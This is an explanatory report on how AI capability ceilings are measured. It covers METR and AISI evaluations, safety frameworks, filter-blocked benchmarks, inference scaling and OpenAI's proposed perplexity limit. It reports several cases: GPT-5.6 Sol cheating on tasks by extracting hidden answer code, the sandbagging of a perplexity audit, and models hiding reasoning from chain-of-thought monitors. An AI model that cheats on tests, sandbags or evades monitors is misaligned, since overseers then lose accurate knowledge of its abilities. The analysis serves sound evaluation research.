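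By early 2026, Claude models were scoring so well on Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show whether a model was below the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the capability claim in the February report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test would miss. But these colleagues use the same tools and share tips, so their answers are far from independent, and they can report only what they have managed to get the model to do.

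METR (2026) accepted that the risk was low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. These views are compatible because METR could also draw on non-public material it had seen and its own knowledge of AI models.

After releasing a preview of its Mythos model, Anthropic wrote that overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and that it would need to make faster progress on reducing risk to keep the overall level low. In the August report, Anthropic begins its argument about misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably can't do much harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that its monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

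In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

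The review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of the report, without the wider access METR later had for its study of AI research. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

If their view is right, errors in capability tests matter much more than they would if the other protections were strong. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing it, misaligned, and able to get past the safeguards. If the best estimate anyone can give is a 50% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk is a quarter of the chance that the model is capable enough. The risk is then 0.5% if there is a 2% chance that the capability tests missed the ability, and 5% if there is a 20% chance. These numbers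 are invented, and the three conditions would not be independent in practice, since a more capable model would also be better at evading safeguards.

Safety that depends on a model's limited ability also tends to be temporary, because developers are trying to make the next model more capable and usually succeed. Better alignment training or monitoring, by contrast, might continue to work for that model. A company that relies on limited ability therefore has to repeat its best elicitation for every important model, including those it uses only internally, and build the other protections before a model reaches the threshold.

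### What companies promise in writing

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how they identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

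Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score for a hypothetical company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion. It would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. That area covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns this into measurable thresholds. A company can model its audit committee on a bank's, but no other industry has a ready-made method for deciding which test score makes an AI model too dangerous.

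All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" to leave themselves discretion over important decisions. If a company promises only to use appropriate elicitation, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the promise. A checkable promise would specify the attacker whose efforts the testers must match, the methods and budget the testers will use, and the point at which they may stop.

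The scores measure what companies wrote, and actual practice could be better or worse. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by training it for harmful uses, which is more informative than a written promise of thorough tests. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible revision unless companies publish and explain their changes. Anthropic's August report has a section on changes to its policy, including revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

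California's SB-53 now gives written promises some legal force. A large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and the law gives a developer little reason to write down exactly how much elicitation it will do, since a precise promise is easier to break.

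## What outside testers and later use reveal

Developers choose their own tests and have a commercial interest in the results, so a claim that a model is below a threshold is more convincing when outsiders reach the same conclusion. But outsiders sometimes can't get a usable score. Even an accurate low score can soon understate what people can do with the same model or its successor.

### When the model cheats

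In June 2026, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol with much more access than a customer gets. METR could use the railfree version and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to running Sol in its own scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's standard set of software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

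The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

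A score that counts cheating as failure can't serve as an upper limit, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Counting the cheating as failure gives 40%, which is the right score for showing what the model can do because it credits only the successes that testers can trust. But the model's real success rate could be as high as 70%, even before any allowance for chance. Discarding the three cheating runs gives 57%, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. METR had particular reason to distrust that assumption, since discarding the runs left it with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

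When a test is meant to show that a capability stays below a threshold, the cautious choice is to count doubtful runs as successes. For Sol, this gives a time horizon too long for METR's tasks to measure, so the test did not establish an upper limit. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts only for chance variation under one scoring rule. Another rule gives a figure nearly seven times the interval's upper end, so 40 hours can't be treated as a limit.

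Fixing the faults and rerunning the tasks might produce a steadier score. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. But a later model with fewer detected cheats might only be better at hiding them, and METR warns that testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the difference. The problem extends beyond Sol and METR's tasks. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

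METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those are sensible grounds, but using OpenAI's scores makes the conclusion less independent than it first appears, and a trend is least helpful for judging a model that departs from it.

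OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that its conclusions did not change as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If developers can stop unfavourable reports, the published ones may be more reassuring than the full set would be, although this one was not very favourable to OpenAI.

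### When a filter blocks the test

Safety filters can cause a similar problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public, plus extra classifiers that flag requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. The programming interface, which most evaluators used, refused flagged requests unless the evaluator chose to send them on to Opus 4.8.

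Evaluators therefore had to find out which model had written a wrong answer, and when they got no answer, they learned nothing about whether Fable could have given one.

Vals AI runs public comparisons of models. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model often refused questions, especially about biology and hacking. When Vals AI used Opus 4.8 for the refused tasks, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

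The gap between these scores means Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable's place. Nobody knows how many of those Fable would have got right, so its own score could be anywhere from 56% to at least 93%. Fable was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered, but that doesn't help much in estimating its knowledge of the subjects the filters blocked, which matter most for a dangerous-capability threshold.

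Averages can hide this problem. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score by only 0.22 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks on its own index, and Anthropic said they occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. These figures are compatible with the nearly 100% refusal rate Vals AI found on biology and cybersecurity questions, because most people use the model for other things.

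Evaluators could also set aside the blocked tasks and score the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. But the two groups contained different tasks, so the gap could reflect the tasks' difficulty as much as the models' ability.

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that the safeguards often stopped the successor, Fable 5.1, after it had started an analysis. By then, the model had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, so the block is easy to mistake for a failed attempt.

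The uncertainty is smaller when filters block fewer tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The score falls to 79.03% if the 23 of 267 tasks that needed help from another model count as failures. Fable 5.1 would therefore have scored between 79% and 88% by itself. Readers can calculate this range if the evaluator publishes the number of blocked tasks, and its upper end is the figure to compare with a threshold.

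Refusals are still useful evidence about what an ordinary customer can get, but testing the underlying ability requires a version without the filters. Fable's evaluators could not switch to Mythos 5, because it was not on public sale. Anthropic reported that outside testing by METR supported its conclusion that Mythos 5 was well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research. Selected testers may therefore be able to examine models that the public cannot, but everyone else then has to rely on those testers and on the terms of their access. Those terms can also deter testers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its reasoning tests on Fable because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

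### When a successor gets through

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

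The difference is too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit after a run of failures. If Sol had also made 12 attempts and failed them all, its success rate would be below 22% with the same confidence.

The conditions of the test affect what the result means for real networks. The router fault let the Astra models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", and plans to test later versions of the network from both outside and inside. Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the attack easier, besides the lack of a security team. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't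 work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The models also had no internet access, which probably made the attack harder because they could not look up techniques or download tools.

Because of these conditions, the Astra models' success does not show that they could evade a good security team. But if Sol had the same advantages, its failure is better evidence of inability than failure on a harder network would have been.

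AISI calls its results a minimum estimate of what the Astra models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of the network, warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. These statements are compatible because AISI is describing the models' performance in the simulation, while Haigh is discussing real organisations.

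Astra's success does not change the finding that Sol failed under the stated conditions, but it does show how quickly a later model can succeed where an earlier one failed. METR published its report on Sol on 26 June, and AISI published its Astra results on 1 December, just over five months later. A developer that had taken Sol's failure as evidence about its next model would have been badly mistaken. The test's builders had made a similar error in their forecast, which is a reason to be wary of any safety margin that relies on predicting progress.

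Other tests still included tasks that Astra could not do. The security company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra and Sol to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". This is evidence of a limit for these two models in Irregular's set-up, but the rapid gains on the other challenges suggest that the limit may not hold for long.

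According to Haigh, AISI's research puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading models, so he expects models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's to become available for anyone to download during 2027. His agency advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### When the same model improves

People can also get more out of an existing model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed published results on techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better, building scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning it. For each one, it estimated how much computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most, it was more than five times as much as was used, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning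 usually cost less than 1% of the original training.

These figures are historical and do not predict the gains available today. Davidson and colleagues compared results from different tasks and ran no experiments. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their models, so outsiders have less to add.

The best recent measurements of such gains concern computation at the time of use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, most models stopped improving well before that point because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Part of the gain came from the scaffold, which summarised earlier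 work so the model could continue for longer.

AISI also measured how the token budget affects time horizons, using the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It reported later in the year that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the leading models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Those models would be well below an eight-hour threshold on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one.

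Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every run would have failed, however many times AISI repeated the test.

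More computation helps more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger compute budgets than usual on five tests. The table shows the average improvement over the usual budget.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
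| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the software tests were small, partly because testers already allowed large budgets for them. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at ten models' results on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges and found that all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

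A model may be able to do better even after its score stops rising. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped, but dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of cases with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. Someone would still have to pick out the good answer. The newest models benefited less from separate attempts and sometimes did better with one long run, so testers need to try both.

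Feedback can also raise a model's score. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 9 points if the models were told nothing about their answers and by 25 if they were told whether each one was correct. An attacker who can check whether an attack worked can give a model this kind of feedback, so a test without it may underestimate what the attacker could achieve.

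### Putting a price on success

Testers can sometimes estimate how a model would perform with more computation than they can provide. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would reach about 41% with 200 million tokens. If the threshold were 40%, a tester who stopped at 50 million would wrongly conclude that the model was below it. Such projections are rough because the success rate may level off, or stay at zero until the budget is large enough to finish the task.

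This is another reason to plot performance against cost, as Wei recommends. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) adds that a raw score is adequate if extra spending hardly changes it.

Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost no attempts succeed, and rises again when the budget is very large, because failing runs continue for too long. The lowest point in between shows what an efficient attacker would have to pay. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50.

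When a model fails every attempt, testers can still estimate the minimum cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and the upper limit on the success rate is *p*, a success costs at least *c*/*p* on average. After twelve failures at $100 each, the upper limit is 22%, so a success would cost at least about $450 on average. The upper limit after *n* failures is close to 3/*n*, so the minimum is roughly a third of what the testers spent in total. To show that a success would cost an attacker more than $1 million on average, they would have to spend about $3 million on failed attempts. This estimate applies only to the set-up they tested, and a better scaffold or cheaper tokens would lower the cost.

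### What a report has to state

Other people can check a ceiling only if they know exactly what the testers measured. They need to know the checkpoint as well as the model's name, because the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints produced different results. McFadyen and colleagues state which checkpoint they used, so readers can match their results to the right version.

A report should also describe the filters and how the testers scored blocked requests. Filters can change while the model's name stays the same. The US government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline three days after its release, and Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a retrained classifier, so a refusal rate measured in June may not apply to the version that customers used in July. Kilo, which makes coding tools, had tested Fable on its first day and repeated the tests on 4 July to see how often another model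 now answered in its place.

Numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each weight or carry out each calculation, is easier to overlook. Companies that host models often reduce it to save money, which can make a model less accurate. Someone who tests a compressed copy of an open-weight model may therefore get a lower score than an attacker who runs the original at full precision.

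The budget should include the number of attempts and the limits on tokens, time, steps and money for each. AISI notes that some organisations now publish such limits but that the practice is not yet consistent. The scaffold description should cover the model's tools, how it kept track of earlier work, whether it could resubmit answers, and what feedback it received. If the model cheated, the report should give the number of affected runs and the score under each way of counting them.

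Readers need the date to know which tools and techniques were available to the testers. A developer can also use it to schedule the next test, which is particularly important when the ceiling depends on what attackers can build around the model.

With these details, "Sol cannot break into a hardened network" could become a claim like this invented one: "In July 2026, the final version of Sol, at full precision and with its cyber filters off, failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, using the attached scaffold and up to 100 million tokens per attempt." Someone with the same access could repeat the test, or double the token budget and see whether the model still fails. They can do this only while the tested version still exists, so a developer that relies on such a claim should keep that version available to outside testers after customers have moved on to the next model.

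## Prediction loss as a shared limit between developers

Tests of hacking or virology cover only the dangers that someone thought to test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that AI developers agree on a limit that does not depend on any particular task. It would be based on how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow as models improved.

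### What log-perplexity measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into an assistant or agent.

To measure a base model, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

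*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *p* is the probability the model gave that token given the earlier ones. A lower *L* means better prediction. Researchers also call *L* cross-entropy loss, pretraining loss, or just loss.

Suppose the text is the code fragment "for i in", split into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.03. The perplexity is *e* to this power, or 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gave the first token a probability of 0.2 and the others the same probabilities, its log-perplexity would be 0.80.

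OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. The table shows Pachocki's figures for the loss, *L*, along with the typical probability of the correct token, *e*⁻ᴸ, calculated on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning (GPT-4) |
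| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open maths problems. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The last row is therefore an extrapolation from a few earlier jumps, and Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be.

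### Why developers might want such a limit

A loss limit could apply to a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. It could also outlast benchmarks, because developers can still measure loss when a model gets every question in a benchmark right. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had the same problem by early 2026.

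Measuring loss also avoids some of the usual causes of a misleadingly low score. Testers don't ask the base model to carry out a dangerous task, so refusals cannot distort the result, and neither can a bad scaffold or a small budget.

A limit on prediction loss also gives earlier warning than a hacking test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in his 4 December reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Before paying to train a model, a developer could therefore forecast whether it would cross the limit, and could then check the forecast during training. A hacking test cannot be run until there is a model to test, and by then employees may already be using it.

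The main alternative that also needs no list of tasks is a limit on training computation, like the one in the EU's AI Act. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation. For this reason, one METR employee, whose personal comments Mowshowitz reprints, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A computation limit at that level would have missed most of them, whereas a loss limit would at least reflect the better predictions that more efficient training produces.

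In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would suggest a slowdown. At seven times the old pace, a gap in loss that would have taken 21 months to close would take three months.

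Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and Pachocki thinks it could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Better base models might then help researchers find the next improvement sooner. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

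The evidence for the acceleration comes from one company's measurements. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test text.

### Ability that loss does not register

Post-training can make a model much more capable without lowering the loss of its base model. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table shows the figures that IT之家 reports.

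| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

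Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it does not capture the advantage a model has when it can spend an hour working through a problem.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Someone tracking only OpenAI's loss would therefore have seen little change during much of the period when capabilities were improving faster.

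The average can also barely change when a model improves on a few important tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a proof, and training raises the model's probability of choosing it from 1% to 50%. If nothing else changes, log-perplexity falls by only 0.004. By comparison, it fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open maths problems.

Loss may still be a good guide to what post-training can bring out. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. Sol's results fit this view. Sol, whose base model has a loss of around 0.82, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Pachocki reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity at losses below 0.8. But OpenAI's later models may also have had better post-training. Mowshowitz also questions whether lower loss caused the breakthroughs in maths, since many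 parts of AI development were improving at the same time.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the same post-training to several base models with different losses, and to several with the same loss but different designs. If models with equal loss differed greatly in hacking ability, loss would be a poor basis for a limit on hacking, even if it predicted average benchmark scores well.

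Developers may not need loss to forecast ability on tasks they already know about. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) found that a simple formula could predict scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to model size stayed fixed. But this method requires a benchmark for each ability, and Pachocki's proposal is meant to avoid that requirement.

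### Comparing one developer with another

A shared limit requires scores that are comparable across companies, but log-perplexity depends heavily on the text used to measure it. A model trained mainly on biology papers would probably predict OpenAI's code badly, yet it might know more about viruses than a model with a much lower loss on that code. Pachocki similarly warns that the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities because of their training data.

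Using a broader mixture of text would help, but a single average could still hide large differences between subjects. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by measuring how well models predict 546 separate kinds of English text and code. Developers could agree on a similar collection and set a limit for each part. But they would then have to decide which subjects to include, so the measure would be less independent of a list of known dangers.

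Scores also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits a model's text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,200-byte file and give it the same probability, whose negative logarithm is 240. One tokeniser splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 400. The first model's log-perplexity is 240/300 = 0.80 and the second's is 240/400 = 0.60, although they predict the file equally well. This difference is larger than the fall in log-perplexity from GPT-4 to the model that began solving open maths problems.

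Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = *L* × *N* / (*B* × ln 2),

where *B* is the number of bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Both models in the example score 0.29. This removes the effect of counting tokens differently, but the developers still have to use the same text, and their models may still have had very different training.

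OpenAI's own curve may have this problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for the tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the newer models would look worse than they are, and some of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might not be real. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 does not have this problem because both models use the same tokeniser.

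Microsoft has published the first directly comparable figure from another company. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the scores needed no conversion. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, supports OpenAI's initiative but describes access to OpenAI's test text as a special case. He thinks other comparisons may need different datasets and scores in bits per byte.

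Other companies may not want a competitor to control the test, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its internal code to all of them. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and run each developer's base model on it. Until then, Mowshowitz thinks each company's own trend is useful even if the absolute numbers can't be compared. A trend can show that a developer is speeding up, but not that two developers have reached the same limit.

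### When developers want a high loss

Developers normally try to lower their loss, but under a limit, a company that wants to keep training has a reason to report a higher loss than its model can achieve. IT之家 reports that Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has also criticised the measure as open to gaming. In a test published in December 2026, edwinagnew__ and Angelou raised a small model's reported perplexity without reducing its mathematics score (*How to cheaply sandbag a perplexity audit*).

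Loss has the same asymmetry as a hacking test, since a high loss might only mean that someone measured it badly or had a reason to make it look high. An outside auditor would need secure access to the base model and would have to check that the developer went on to use that same model. The auditor could also compare the model's loss with its performance on ordinary tasks and investigate any mismatch.

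A company could also obey the limit but put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this might make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase a score or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models were slightly less misaligned, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A developer that met the limit by giving a weaker base model more reinforcement learning might therefore produce a worse-behaved system. But Kaplan cautions that these scores are harder to interpret as models become more aware of being evaluated.

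### Why the milestone concerns monitoring

A limit on prediction loss may be most useful for restricting what a model can do without writing down its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity are consistently better at solving problems without a written chain of thought. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would see less of how such a model reached its answer.

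This makes the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 less damaging to Pachocki's proposal. o3 learned to reason at length in writing, which gives a monitor text to read. A model with lower prediction loss might do more of that reasoning internally. If the purpose of the limit is to keep models from becoming too capable to monitor, it makes some sense to restrict reductions in loss while allowing progress in written reasoning.

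Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and says Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when told to. Kaplan still thinks developers can catch particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as breaking out of a restricted environment or tampering with a test, if they make the monitoring models more capable as the monitored ones improve.

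On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI developed the company's proposal further in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the document describes perplexity, used with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its progress on perplexity.

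The essay argues for limits on how far AI surpasses people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants shared standards so that a cautious company does not lose out to its competitors. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as accepting that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment".

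The first judgement is where to set the limit, and Pachocki's post does not name a number. Pachocki expects new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so a cautious limit would have to be above that range. But the same reduction in loss may matter more at some levels than at others. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable loss, compared with only 13% if the floor were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a safety margin that was generous at 0.90 might be too small at 0.72.

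### Turning a loss limit into a capability ceiling

A loss limit directly restricts how well the participating developers' base models can predict the chosen text. To cap capability, developers would also need an upper limit on what post-training could add, and no one has established one. In Kaplan's comparison, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses were almost the same. Users can get further capability from a released model by giving it better tools and larger token budgets.

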